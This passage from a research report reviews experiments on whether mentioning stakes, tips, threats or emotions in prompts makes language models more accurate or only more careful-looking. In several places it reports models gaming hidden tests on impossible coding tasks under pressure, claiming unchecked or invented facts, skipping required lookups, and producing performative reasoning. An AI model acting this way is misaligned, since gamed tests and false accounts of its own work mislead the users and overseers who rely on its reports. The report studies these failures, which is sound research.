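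The view that models read a stakes cue as an implied request for detail is hard to separate from the preference-training view, because models learn to follow requests partly through preference training, and graders may be right to reward extra detail after such a cue. The disagreement is then about whether the added detail is useful. A model responding to an implied request should behave much as it does when someone asks openly for a detailed answer, and it should stay brief if the user says the matter is important but they need only a single number. A model that has learned to display care might still add something, such as an unsupported claim to have checked the number.

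### What each view predicts

Several of these views could be partly true. A model might learn a weak association from human writing, which preference training then strengthens, and the longer answers might also be more accurate on some problems. The table gives the predictions of each view taken alone. A "gap" is a difference between answers to incentive prompts and answers to neutral prompts.

| View | Correctness | Appearance | Before and after preference training |
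|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training taught a display of care | Little or no change | More visible diligence | Small gap or none before; a wider one after, beyond what the starting model's spread explains |
| Stakes cues produce better work | Higher where longer reasoning helps | Longer reasoning, though the final answer may look the same | A gap in correctness can exist before; training that rewards correct answers may widen it |
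| Verbal incentives do nothing | No change | No change beyond the effect of any rewording | No gap at either stage |
| Models imitate human replies | Higher only if the imitated replies involve better work | More visible diligence | Gap already present before; no extra reward for diligence after a cue is needed to keep it |
| Models read an implied request for detail | Higher only if the detail helps to reach the answer | About the same change as after an open request for detail | Gap grows as the model learns to follow instructions, with or without preference training |

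## Whether mentioning stakes makes answers more correct

If a stakes cue makes a model work harder, its answers should be right more often, at least on problems where extra work helps. The first large study reported gains in correctness in 2023. Later experiments, using newer models and problems whose answers a program can check, have mostly found average effects close to zero.

### The first experiments

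Li and colleagues tested their eleven sentences, a method they call EmotionPrompt, mainly in two ways. A program scored six models, from Flan-T5-Large to GPT-4, on 45 short tasks with known answers, and people rated GPT-4's answers to open questions.

A typical emotional sentence raised the automatic scores only slightly. On 24 fairly simple tasks from the Instruction Induction benchmark, average accuracy rose from 51.65% with the original prompts to 51.98% with the emotional ones. Three models improved and three got worse, including GPT-4, which fell from 80.75% to 78.96%. When the prompts also contained five worked examples, all six models improved, and the average rose from 47.97% to 50.02%. On 21 harder tasks from BIG-Bench, where 0 means random guessing and 100 means expert performance, the average rose from 10.16 to 10.61.

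The paper's abstract gives much larger figures, a relative improvement of 8% on the first benchmark and 115% on the second. Relative gains can be large when the starting score is low. For example, with instructions generated by another program, the average BIG-Bench score rose from 2.39 to 5.20, more than double but still far closer to guessing than to expertise.

Li and colleagues also report the score of the best sentence, which was 55.24% on Instruction Induction. This score overstates how good the sentence is, because the sentence was chosen on the same tasks used to score it. If all eleven sentences were equally useless and their scores differed only through noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would still beat their average by about 3.2 points. The actual gap is 3.3 points. The sentence about the user's career came first on Instruction Induction but did poorly on BIG-Bench,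 so its win may be partly luck.

Another test used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, with language models judging whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. ChatGPT improved on both counts when the prompt included a sentence about the user's career. For Vicuna, a small open model, the same sentence raised the share of true answers from 77% to 97% but cut informative ones from 32% to zero. An answer can count as true on this benchmark without giving any information, so Vicuna had probably become evasive.

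### Why the human ratings can't settle it

The gains were larger when people scored the answers. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 answer 30 questions twice, once with an emotional sentence and once without, and asked 106 people to rate both answers from 1 to 5 for performance, truthfulness and responsibility. The emotional prompts raised the ratings by 10.9% on average.

The performance scale rewarded visible diligence. To earn a 5, an answer needed proficient expression, clear logic and "illustrative examples". An answer that addressed the question adequately, clearly and logically earned a 3. If an emotional sentence in the prompt led GPT-4 to add examples and tidy its structure, the rating would rise even if every fact stayed the same. Li and colleagues describe the answers to emotional prompts as better organised and richer in supporting evidence.

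The truthfulness scale looks more promising, but its ratings depend on how much the raters knew. The questions covered law, finance, biology and other fields, and ten came from TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to draw false answers from models. Ninety-five of the raters were aged 20 to 25, and about 90% were students. A fluent wrong answer about finance could easily have convinced many of them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings varied widely and that people judge the same answer differently.

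The 10.9% could reflect improved content, improved presentation or both. To distinguish them, the study would have had to check each answer against a reference and then compare the ratings of equally correct answers.

### Tips and threats

Salinas and Morstatter avoided the problem by using classification tasks, where a chosen label is either right or wrong. They added a sentence about tipping "for a perfect response" to 11,000 questions from eleven tasks. The table gives each model's accuracy.

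| Added sentence | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 57.7% | 65.0% | 78.6% |
| Refusal to tip | 35.3% | 55.2% | 63.1% | 78.0% |
| Tip of \$1 | 52.0% | 57.9% | 62.1% | 78.2% |
| Tip of \$10 | 52.6% | 56.1% | 61.0% | 78.3% |
| Tip of \$100 | 50.6% | 54.0% | 59.0% | 78.2% |
| Tip of \$1,000 | 47.8% | 52.0% | 56.9% | 78.1% |

The smallest model gained about ten points from a \$1 tip, which is far too much to be chance on 11,000 questions. But rephrasing the question as a command, without mentioning money, also raised its score by 7.6 points, so much of the gain could come from sensitivity to wording. The largest Llama got worse with every tip, and all three Llama models did worse with \$1,000 than with \$1. ChatGPT's accuracy hardly changed. If larger tips led models to answer more carefully, accuracy should rise with the size of the tip,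 but in this experiment it mostly fell.

Informal tests in early 2024 had ChatGPT write stories of exactly 200 characters, a requirement that a program can check. The promised rewards ranged from \$500 to world peace, and the threats from a fine to death. Some rewards and threats brought the stories closer to the right length, but most of the differences were small enough to be chance. GPT-4 then scored short news articles written from prompts with 100 combinations of reward and threat. The scores showed no pattern, and one of the best articles came from a prompt with neither.

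In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, a more careful study on newer benchmarks, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) also found that neither tips nor threats meaningfully affected performance on challenging academic questions. Changing the prompt sometimes changed results on individual questions dramatically, but they found no reliable way to predict which questions a given prompt would help. Someone who sees a threat work on one problem could therefore wrongly conclude that threats help in general.

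### A bonus for each correct answer

Belotti and colleagues tested the effect of promising pay on eight tasks that economists use to measure people's effort, such as adding numbers, counting the zeros in a table and copying distorted text. They used 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between February 2025 and March 2026. Each model did each task 20 times per prompt, for a total of 3,680 answers per prompt. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the solution exactly. They filed their plan for the study in advance (pre-registration), which limits the freedom to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

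Accuracy was 68.5% with a neutral prompt, which told the model to solve each task as accurately as possible, and 68.6% with a prompt that promised \$0.50 per correct answer. To separate the effect of promising money from that of merely mentioning it, another prompt said that there was no payment or bonus, and accuracy was 68.1%. Money might not affect a model because it can't spend any, so two more prompts told the model that it was a human participant in an experiment. Accuracy was 68.6% both with and without the bonus.

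They then estimated the effects of all the prompts together with a regression:

log[p / (1 − p)] = constant + prompt effect + model effect + task effect

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. The model and task effects account for some models being stronger and some tasks harder. The prompt effect is the remaining shift in the log-odds relative to the neutral prompt. For the promised bonus it was 0.005, with a standard error of 0.07, and no prompt had a statistically significant effect. Several of the printed p-values are above 1, which is impossible for a probability, but the estimates are so small relative to their standard errors that the conclusion doesn't depend on those p-values.

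The standard error also shows how large an effect the experiment could have missed. A 95% interval for the bonus runs from about −0.13 to 0.14, which corresponds to accuracy between 47% and 53% on a task that a model gets right half the time. Across the actual mix of easy and hard tasks, the interval is narrower, about one and a half percentage points either way. Promising money is therefore very unlikely to have a large general benefit under these conditions, but a gain of one point is possible.

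The average effect could be near zero because some models improve with the bonus while others get worse. Belotti and colleagues checked for this by comparing each model's accuracy on each task with and without the bonus. Most of the differences were within ten points, or two answers out of 20, and the same model often scored higher with the bonus on one task and lower on another. The differences under ordinary prompts also did not resemble those under prompts that told the model it was human. If the bonus really improved a model's accuracy at Sudoku, for example, the gain should have appeared under both kinds of prompt.

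This check is weak for any single pairing of model and task, though. If a model solves a task half the time, the difference in success rate between two sets of 20 attempts has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points from chance alone. A real gain of ten points would be too small to distinguish from chance variation.

Four of the tasks also left little room for improvement. In the neutral condition, the models averaged 100% on addition, 97.6% on finding a pair of numbers with a given sum, 94.1% on decoding letters and 90.0% on completing sequences. Even if the bonus had removed every error on these tasks, the overall average would have risen by only 2.3 points.

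The other four tasks left plenty of room for improvement, with average scores of 77.4% for distorted text, 37.0% for copying strings of symbols, 27.2% for counting zeros and 25.0% for Sudoku. None was beyond current models. GPT-5.2 solved 85% of the Sudoku puzzles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro counted the zeros correctly 85% of the time. But three of these tasks depend heavily on reading an image accurately, and a model that misreads a symbol may gain nothing from thinking longer. Sudoku is the task most likely to show a benefit from extra reasoning, but the experiment's token limit could have cut off a model that reasoned for longer.

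The result counts against the idea that models generally perform better when promised a reward. It doesn't show whether incentive prompts have no effect or preference training taught models to look careful, because accuracy would stay about the same if either were true.

### Emotional wording

Several 2026 studies tested emotional wording instead of payment. This is a less direct test of stakes, since a user can be sad or angry without having anything to lose, but the studies cover a much wider range of wording and tasks.

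*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* covers six emotions (happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust and surprise) and six benchmarks in mathematics, medicine, reading, common sense, social situations and general reasoning. The researchers began each question with a short sentence that GPT-4o had written for it in the user's voice, such as "I'm absolutely terrified of making the wrong decision here". They tested Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 with no randomness in word choice. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. The changes varied most on questions about social situations, but the same emotion could help one model and hurt another.

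They also checked whether the sentences were too mild or too artificial. On medical questions, they compared "I am afraid" with "very afraid" and "extremely afraid", and did the same for the other emotions. Stronger wording made little further difference, with a slight downward trend. Sentences written by graduate students gave much the same results as those written by GPT-4o.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, four models scored between 93.9% and 95.0% without an emotional sentence in the prompt. Adding one before, inside or after the question changed accuracy by between -1.8 and +0.7 points, while paraphrasing the question lowered it by 1.3 to 7.8 points. Ordinary rewording can therefore affect accuracy more than an emotional sentence does, although scores this high leave little room for gains.

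One result suggests that the near-zero averages hide differences between questions. The researchers trained a small network to choose an emotion for each question, using records of which emotions had led to correct answers on other questions. On five benchmarks, its choices did at least as well as the average of the six fixed emotions, and often better. The researchers conclude that an emotion's effect depends on the question. But a network that had learned only which emotion suited each benchmark would also beat the average of all six, so this comparison is only modest evidence that the effect can be predicted question by question. If it can, the swings that Meincke and colleagues found unpredictable might be partly systematic.

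Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, reported slightly more encouraging results for GPT-4o mini. They tested how sentences expressing joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity, at intensities from 1 to 10, affected accuracy on factual questions. The relative change in accuracy ranged from a 0.1% loss with anger to a 2.2% gain with encouragement. But accuracy without any emotional sentence varied more than that, from 89% to 93% across groups of tests. They ran no significance tests and call the value of emotional prompts for accuracy uncertain.

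### Desperate users

The emotional test that comes closest to mentioning stakes is EMOFACT, a benchmark from *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026). It adds a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each of 1,664 questions from ten existing tests. In some desperate versions, the user has a deadline in 30 minutes or will lose a scholarship without the right answer within the hour. Others express only despair, and the results don't separate the two kinds.

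The table shows two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size. The honesty test, MASK, uses prompts that pressure a model to contradict its stated beliefs, such as a request for an article that calls the moon landing a hoax. It doesn't directly measure whether answers are correct.

| Model and test | No added sentence | Desperate | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, school mathematics | 44% | 53% | 53% |
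| DeepSeek, school mathematics | 83% | 78% | 79% |
| Llama, medical reasoning | 43% | 25% | 39% |
| DeepSeek, medical reasoning | 51% | 44% | 48% |
| Llama, honesty | 36% | 58% | 43% |
| DeepSeek, honesty | 62% | 73% | 66% |

Llama gained nine points in mathematics with the desperate sentences, but it gained the same with the happy ones and slightly more with the angry and sad ones. The gain therefore didn't come from mentioning something to lose. A comparison of only neutral and desperate prompts would have suggested that desperation makes a model try harder, which is a good reason to include other kinds of added sentences in any test of stakes.

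In medicine, the desperate sentences clearly lowered Llama's accuracy. It sometimes replied to an emotional medical question with crisis support details instead of an answer. Averaged over the four emotions, its accuracy was 42% when the sentence came before the question and 17% when it came after. A plausible explanation is that Llama treated the last thing the user wrote as the real request. If so, its accuracy fell because the cue changed which task the model performed.

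The honesty scores rose for both models and for all four versions that Shi and colleagues had trained further on warm or varied tones. The researchers suggest that emotional wording may make models respond more carefully. The crisis-support replies are another possible explanation. A model that comforts a distressed user instead of writing the hoax article avoids contradicting its beliefs, so it might score as honest without taking more care.

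These results come from small models, and the medical and honesty tests used only 100 questions each, so the smaller changes in the table could be chance. Still, an emotional cue can have large effects in either direction for some models on some tasks, even though most of these experiments found essentially no effect on average.

### Long and open-ended tasks

Most of the evidence so far comes from questions with short answers. A program can mark such answers reliably, but the questions give a model few chances to benefit from checking its work, trying another approach or noticing a problem that nobody mentioned. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* lists open-ended generation among the settings where effects might be larger or different.

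Small improvements can also add up over a long task. Suppose a program works only if all 50 of its steps are right, and a model gets each step right 98% of the time, independently of the others. The program would then work 36% of the time. If a stakes cue raised the model's success rate on each step to 98.5%, the program would work 47% of the time. A half-point improvement is well inside the margin of error in the experiment by Belotti and colleagues, so their result can't rule out a useful effect.

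More persistence could plausibly improve debugging. In *Trust Over Fear*, WUJI (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 nine real problems from a software project of about 3,000 lines. One version of the prompt contained threats such as "Deliver excellence or be replaced", one expressed trust in the model, and one had no motivational wording. Over five runs of each version, the model found an average of 38.6 hidden problems per run without motivational wording, 42.4 with threats and 48.2 with trust. The difference between threats and no motivational wording wasn't statistically significant.

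Each version had only five runs, and the results varied widely between runs, so the threats could have had any effect from a small loss to a gain of about a third. The trust prompt did better, but it also included a five-step debugging method and other advice, so it changed the task as well as the tone. The scoring is also weak because the person who decided what counted as a hidden problem had written the trust prompt. An earlier round of the same study lists 51 hidden problems for the trust prompt out of a total of 33. A count of reported problems reflects both correctness and visible diligence unless someone confirms that each one is a real defect.

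Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, tested two models on 60 personal-assistant tasks with verifiable results, for a total of 240 runs. Persuasive wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on the verified success rate (p = 0.62). Su also tested a policy that changed the agent's resources, such as the choice of model and the amount of computation. On the hardest group of tasks, this policy raised success from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost.

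The second result helps interpret the first because it shows that the models could do better on the hardest tasks with more computation. If persuasive wording had led them to use much more computation on their own, some of the same gain might have appeared. But the experiment is too small to rule out a modest benefit from persuasive wording. For example, a comparison of two groups of 120 runs with success rates near 80% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and the improvement in the imaginary 50-step program would fall just outside that margin.

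## Whether mentioning stakes makes answers look more careful

Most experiments found about the same accuracy with and without an incentive prompt. The answers could still differ in length, tone and layout, where a learned display of care could show. Few researchers have compared these features between a prompt that mentions stakes and a neutral one. Much of the detailed evidence comes from related prompts that mention an exam, a reviewer or a preferred tone.

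### Answer length

*Motivation in Large Language Models* reports the largest set of measurements. Five models answered 1,305 varied requests, both without an added sentence and with each of ten added sentences. The table gives their average answer length in tokens for the neutral prompt and three stakes cues: a promised \$1,000 reward, a threatened loss of money and a threatened punishment.

| Model | Neutral | Reward | Loss | Punishment |
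|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 512 | 461 | 598 | 391 |
| GPT-4o mini | 504 | 501 | 538 | 419 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 527 | 455 | 484 | 303 |
| Mistral 7B | 452 | 440 | 470 | 426 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 761 | 830 | 845 | 583 |

The threatened loss lengthened answers in four of the five models, by 4% to 17%. Llama's answers became 8% shorter, although the paper's text describes the increase as consistent. The threat of punishment shortened answers in every model, by 24% on average. The promised reward lengthened Gemini's answers by 9% and shortened the other four models' answers, although GPT-4o mini's drop of three tokens could be due to chance.

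Eight of the ten sentences were meant to motivate. Average answer length rose with only two of them, the threatened loss and an appeal to a sense of purpose, and fell with the other six. The threat of punishment shortened answers by a quarter, even though it implied that the task mattered. A model that had learned to write more whenever a lot is at stake shouldn't do that. Calling the task meaningless had nearly the same effect, shortening answers by 30%, so that drop alone doesn't show that models write less when less is at stake. The models seem to have reacted to each sentence differently, not to a general signal of importance.

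Gemini's results come closest to what the preference-training view predicts. With the threatened loss, its answers grew by 11% and an automated judge's rating of their effort rose from 5.80 to 5.92 out of 7, while the rating of overall performance fell from 5.46 to 5.35. The performance rating fell for the other four models too, though two of those drops could be due to chance. The researchers capped every answer at 1,000 tokens, which might explain part of the fall. Longer answers were more likely to be cut off, and the judge may have marked them down as incomplete. The cap also hides some of any increase in length. In addition, 70 of the requests were unethical or illegal and 169 called for physical actions, so a cue could change the average length by changing how often a model declined.

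None of these five models writes a separate chain of thought before answering. No study published in 2026 appears to compare how many reasoning tokens reasoning models use with and without a stakes cue. Belotti and colleagues published token totals only for their neutral prompt.

### Exam-like prompts

Ahmed and colleagues measured style in much more detail, but in a single model, GPT-OSS-20B. Their main comparison used the same problems with two prompts. One resembled an exam, with a header like a marking scheme and a request for step-by-step working, while the other casually asked for just the answer. The problems included long multiplication, converting numbers between bases and finding the day of the week for a date. They ran each prompt 50 times at medium reasoning effort and 50 times at high.

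The exam-like prompt lengthened the model's reasoning from 886 to 1,249 characters at medium effort and from 729 to 1,025 at high effort. Out of 50 problems, the model answered one more correctly at medium effort and six more at high effort. A gain of six would be useful if it were real, but chance could easily produce it unless the model was already close to perfect on these problems. Across problems, changes in reasoning length and accuracy were only weakly correlated (0.07 at medium effort and 0.27 at high effort). The share of replies containing only a number, which is what a program reading them would need, fell by about 40 percentage points.

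Some of this extra length is what the prompt asked for, and the same is true of the comparison with the largest effect on length. There, a prompt that said "your reasoning will be reviewed, show steps" produced longer reasoning than one that asked for only the final answer as briefly as possible, by 1,296 characters at medium effort and 1,111 at high effort. Correct answers went from 16 to 15 out of 24 runs at medium effort and from 16 to 18 at high effort. Isolating the effect of being watched would require that both prompts ask for steps or that neither does.

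In the main comparison, the high effort setting produced shorter reasoning than the medium setting with both prompts, so the settings may not differ in the way their names suggest.

Code repair gives a cleaner comparison because both prompts required the same format. The model had to fix a short faulty program and return only the corrected code inside a marked block. A checker assessed this wrapper and the code separately, searching the code for patterns that a proper fix would contain. At high effort, the wrapper was right in all 19 replies to the exam-like prompt and in 14 of 19 replies to the casual one. The code passed the pattern check in eight of 19 replies to each prompt. At medium effort, the wrapper was right in 19 replies to the exam-like prompt and 18 replies to the casual one, and the code passed in seven replies to each.

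By this measure, the exam-like wording therefore improved the formatting of the answers but left the quality of the repairs unchanged. The checker never ran the code, so it could reject a working fix or accept a broken one, and 19 programs are too few to rule out a modest improvement. The exam-like prompt also made the model follow its instructions more strictly here, so the result isn't simply a case of showing off. Explanations outside the block, which break the required format, were more common after the casual prompt.

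A test with academic references gave a similar result. The strict prompt demanded exactly three DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers give to papers, and forbade hedging. The lenient prompt allowed the model to give fewer or to admit that it was unsure. With the strict prompt, the model supplied three identifiers in seven of 20 replies at medium effort and in five of 20 at high effort, and none in the rest. About three-quarters of the replies to the lenient prompt also contained none, so the demand for rigour made references only slightly more common. The scoring program checked only the form of the identifiers, so it is unclear how many belonged to real papers.

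### Praise for caution

In their experiment closest to an incentive prompt, Ahmed and colleagues compared two kinds of promised praise. One prompt praised caution and rewarded the model for hedging if it was uncertain, while the other praised competence and rewarded confident, concise answers. The table gives the results as counts out of 24 runs.

| Effort and kind of praise | Correct | Hedged | Number only |
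|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, caution | 15 | 3 | 24 |
| Medium, competence | 15 | 1 | 22 |
| High, caution | 19 | 4 | 24 |
| High, competence | 16 | 1 | 22 |

Accuracy was the same at medium effort. At high effort it was 0.792 with praise for caution and 0.667 with praise for competence, a difference of three answers. An approximate 95% interval for the difference between two proportions, with n runs each, is:

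p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 · √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n] = 0.125 ± 0.249

The true effect could therefore be anything from a loss of 12 percentage points to a gain of 37. Both prompts used the same problems, so comparing the results problem by problem would be more sensitive, but the result would still be inconclusive. Even in the most favourable case, where only three problems changed and all three went from wrong to right, chance alone would make all three change in the same direction a quarter of the time. An experiment would need about 195 runs per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

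Ahmed and colleagues also found the exact reverse when they put an exam-like header in Urdu above similar problems. At high effort, the model got 16 of 24 right with that header and 19 of 24 right after a casual English prompt. Chance explains both results more simply than the idea that caution helped in the first and exam-like wording hurt in the second.

Praise for caution also halved confident errors, from eight to four. The paper defines these as wrong answers with neither hedging nor a refusal. The counts fit only the high-effort runs, where the model gave eight wrong answers after praise for competence and five after praise for caution. The difference in accuracy therefore accounts for three of the four avoided errors, and added hedging accounts for at most one. At least three of the four hedged replies must also have been correct, so the hedging did little to warn a reader which answers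 were wrong, though four replies are weak evidence.

Without a neutral prompt, there's no way to tell whether praise for caution made the model more careful or praise for competence made it less so. Each prompt also described the desired style, so extra hedging after a promise to reward hedging could just be the model following instructions. A statement like "this is very important to my career" doesn't specify a tone.

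When the prompt included praise for caution, the hidden reasoning grew by about 550 characters at both effort settings, while the visible answer got shorter. This fits poorly with the idea that the model was trying to look careful, since a model that had learned to impress graders should show its care in the visible answer. Preference training could still have affected the hidden reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. But the simpler reading is that the prompt led the model to deliberate for longer, which may or may not have improved the answer.

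Two inconsistencies weaken this evidence. The paper describes the reasoning as hidden in its results section, but its appendix defines the measure as the length of visible steps. Also, with praise for caution, the program classified every reply as a bare number but also classified some of them as hedged. A bare number can't contain a word like "probably", so the program may have found the hedging in the reasoning. If so, longer reasoning could raise the hedging count by itself, because a longer text has more chances to include such a word.

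### Caveats when the pressure rises

For some tasks, the most useful part of a careful answer is a warning that the request can't be met. In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave a very small open model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, four programming tasks that are impossible as stated, such as finding the largest number in any list without looking through it. After the first attempt, the model received one of eight follow-up messages. A program then searched its final reply for phrases such as "impossible" or "general case".

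Seven of 20 replies acknowledged the problem after a calm message, and two did after a threat that the project would be cut. None did when the message said that senior leaders were watching and would judge the team by the result. Nine of the 20 replies to this last message contained code that passed hidden tests, compared with one of 20 after the calm message. No program can do these tasks within the rules, so the code that passed had probably broken them. With higher stakes, the work thus looked more finished and fewer replies admitted the problem, which is the opposite of adding caveats when something important is at risk.

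However, the calm message told the model that the constraint couldn't be satisfied honestly and asked for the most truthful answer, so part of the gap is the effect of asking for honesty. The threat also mentioned that nobody was checking the hidden tests, which comes close to inviting the model to cheat. A keyword search can miss admissions that use other words. A model this small may also behave quite differently from the ones most people use.

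Stakes can make answers more cautious when they come from the subject of the question. *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) studied a pattern in a model's activations (the numbers its layers pass to one another) that is associated with high-stakes questions. Adding this pattern while the model answered an everyday question, such as whether to take a walk or do some stretching, made the answer more cautious and hesitant. Subtracting it during serious questions made the answers more confident and directive. The change grew with the amount added or subtracted.

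This finding gives some support to a version of the "evaluation context" conjecture in which a model has an internal variable for seriousness that controls its tone. The finding is relevant here only if mentioning stakes changes that same variable. Adding a sentence about someone's career to an arithmetic problem may not change it, because the problem itself is no more serious than before.

### When longer reasoning is real work

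Longer reasoning could be a performance, or it could be what produces the answer. One way to find out is to see whether the answer is already fixed while the model is still writing. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did this with two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They used three methods to predict the model's final answer from each point in its chain of thought:

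1. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, predicted the answer from the model's internal state.
2. The researchers cut off the reasoning and forced the model to answer immediately.
3. A second language model read the text so far and judged which answer it was heading for, if any.

If the first two methods succeed long before the third, the model has in effect settled on an answer while its text still sounds undecided. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. It was common on MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects that mostly require recall. When asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe had predicted its final answer with more than 90% confidence from the first step.

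On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods had low accuracy at first and improved together, so the written steps appear to have contributed to the answer. The researchers compared how quickly the probe's and the reader's accuracy changed over the course of the text. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference in slope was 0.417 on the recall questions and only 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so a fair amount of its reasoning on hard questions may have been performative too. Smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, which do worse on the recall questions, showed a smaller gap between what the probe could predict and what the reader could tell from the text.

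Stopping the model once the probe was confident enough saved up to 80% of the tokens on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1, stopping at 95% confidence on the recall questions saved 68% of the tokens, and stopping at 80% confidence on the science questions saved 50%. Both times it kept 97% of its original performance.

Moments when the text changed course were better signs of real uncertainty. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation in 2.0% of steps when the probe had been confident throughout, and in 4.5% of steps otherwise. These rates suggest a weaker link than the one described in the paper's abstract, according to which such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The moments also did not reliably coincide with the shifts. In some combinations of model and question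 set, the text tended to change course after the internal shift, and in others it changed first or there was no clear pattern.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found something similar in nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. At each step, they compared an internal signal of commitment to the answer with whether the text had stated the answer yet. The two agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches, the internal signal had stopped changing while the text still read as deliberation. Replacing the text of these steps changed accuracy by only 0.002. But agreement tended to be lowest where writing out the reasoning helped accuracy most, so a chain of thought can help a model reach its answer even if it is a poor record of when the model reached it.

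Idle reasoning can arise without an audience, though the term "performative" suggests one. Boppana and colleagues connect idle reasoning with training that rewards the final result. Such training does little to discourage extra words or to make the text reveal a conclusion early, so long traces can persist even if no grader prefers them. Long reasoning after a stakes cue would therefore be weak evidence for the preference-training view, even if most of it turned out to be idle.

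Reasoning that rarely changes an answer may also be worth having. Suppose a model has settled on an answer that is right 95% of the time, and a further check would catch one error in five. The check would change one answer in a hundred, which would not justify the extra tokens for a film quiz but could be worthwhile for a drug dose. A probe would classify nearly all of this checking as performative, because it usually confirms the answer the model had already settled on. If a stakes cue lengthened the reasoning after the answer had settled, the extra reasoning might be an empty display or a sensible precaution, and only the rate of corrected errors could show which.

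Extra checking corrects errors on some tasks. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), adding a long stretch of other text to difficult mathematics problems shortened the models' reasoning and made them less likely to do things like verify a result. When the researchers appended "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of the reasoning, both models they tested reasoned for longer and got more answers right.

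Factual questions are different, because thinking for longer can't supply a fact that the model never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) examined GPT-OSS-20B, the model that Ahmed and colleagues used. In one example, the model expressed doubt early in its reasoning but gradually settled on a wrong answer, and such answers often came with invented details. In a set of short factual questions, the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. The model also repeated the wrong answer more often at high effort. A stakes cue that made this model think for longer could therefore lead it to give a wrong answer more confidently.

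How a model uses extra tokens seems to matter more than how many it uses. Wang and colleagues found that the opening word that improved their model's mathematics still helped when they cut all answers to the same length of 1,000 tokens or more. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Adding one line that forced the model to state the irrelevant number reduced anchoring on every question, which no increase in deliberation did. A specific instruction to check something may therefore work better than a reminder that the answer is important.

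### Claims of checks that were never made

A longer answer isn't necessarily a more careful one, but a claim to have checked something is either true or false. If mentioning stakes made models claim to have checked their work more often without making them actually check it more often, the case that they have learned to look careful would be much stronger.

Models do present unchecked statements as established. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Claude Fable 5 reported accurate figures from result files and three unsupported claims about how an experiment worked in the same confident tone. When the user challenged it, the model described the unsupported claims as "statements I invented to sound complete". This is weak evidence that the model made them to look thorough. It wrote the explanation after the user had found the problem, when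 an apology was the natural reply, and its account of its own motives may be as unreliable as the claims it was retracting.

Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, measured a related failure. Two models had to say whether exactly one candidate in a small table qualified, but one relevant entry was missing. The instructions said to treat missing entries as unknown and not to guess, and the models could look up the entry with a single tool call. Qwen3-32B still gave a definite answer without the lookup in 33 of 512 runs, while Gemma 4 looked up the entry every time.

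The design distinguishes unsupported answers from wrong ones. In an earlier round, Qwen made 21 unsupported claims, of which 11 were right, so a test that scored only correctness would have missed about half of them. Bronder then gave the model another turn in each of the 33 cases. The model withdrew its claim every time the new turn contained evidence against the answer, but never when the turn contained no information. This result may not hold for other models or less artificial tasks.

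These prompts didn't mention any stakes, and no study from 2026 appears to have counted unperformed checks with and without a stakes cue. Bronder's set-up could be adapted to count them, because a log of tool calls shows whether the model looked anything up. A researcher would add a stakes cue to half of the prompts, ask for a short explanation with each answer, and count both the lookups and the claims of having verified the entry. If the cue increased lookups, it would have made the model check more, but if it increased claims without lookups, it would only have made the answers look more careful. An experiment would need about 700 runs per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a cue that halved Qwen's rate of unsupported answers from 6.4% to 3.2%.

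## What human raters reward

Preference training favors answers that merely look careful only if graders reward that appearance. This report covers human raters before other graders because RLHF began with their choices.

Raters have to judge answers even when they can't check them. People in that position often answer an easier question instead, usually without noticing, which psychologists call attribute substitution. A rater asked whether tax advice is right may instead judge whether someone put effort into it, and length, layout and shown steps all seem to be signs of effort.

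Relying on such signs can be sensible. Suppose that the quality of answers varies with a variance of 1. The rater's own check gives a noisy reading of the quality, with an error variance of C, and the signs of effort give another, with an error variance of V. If the errors are independent and everything follows a bell curve, the best estimate of quality gives the signs of effort this weight:

weight on effort = (1/V) / (1 + 1/C + 1/V)

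When V is 4, effort is a poor guide to quality. A rater who can check well (C = 0.25) should then give effort a weight of 0.05. The weight rises to 0.17 for a rater who checks badly (C = 4) and to 0.20 for one who can't check at all.

This formula has no term for stakes. A rater who thinks an answer matters has no more reason to trust its length, and has some reason to check the answer more carefully, which lowers C and therefore the weight on effort. High stakes raise that weight only when the content is also harder to check.

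### The effort heuristic

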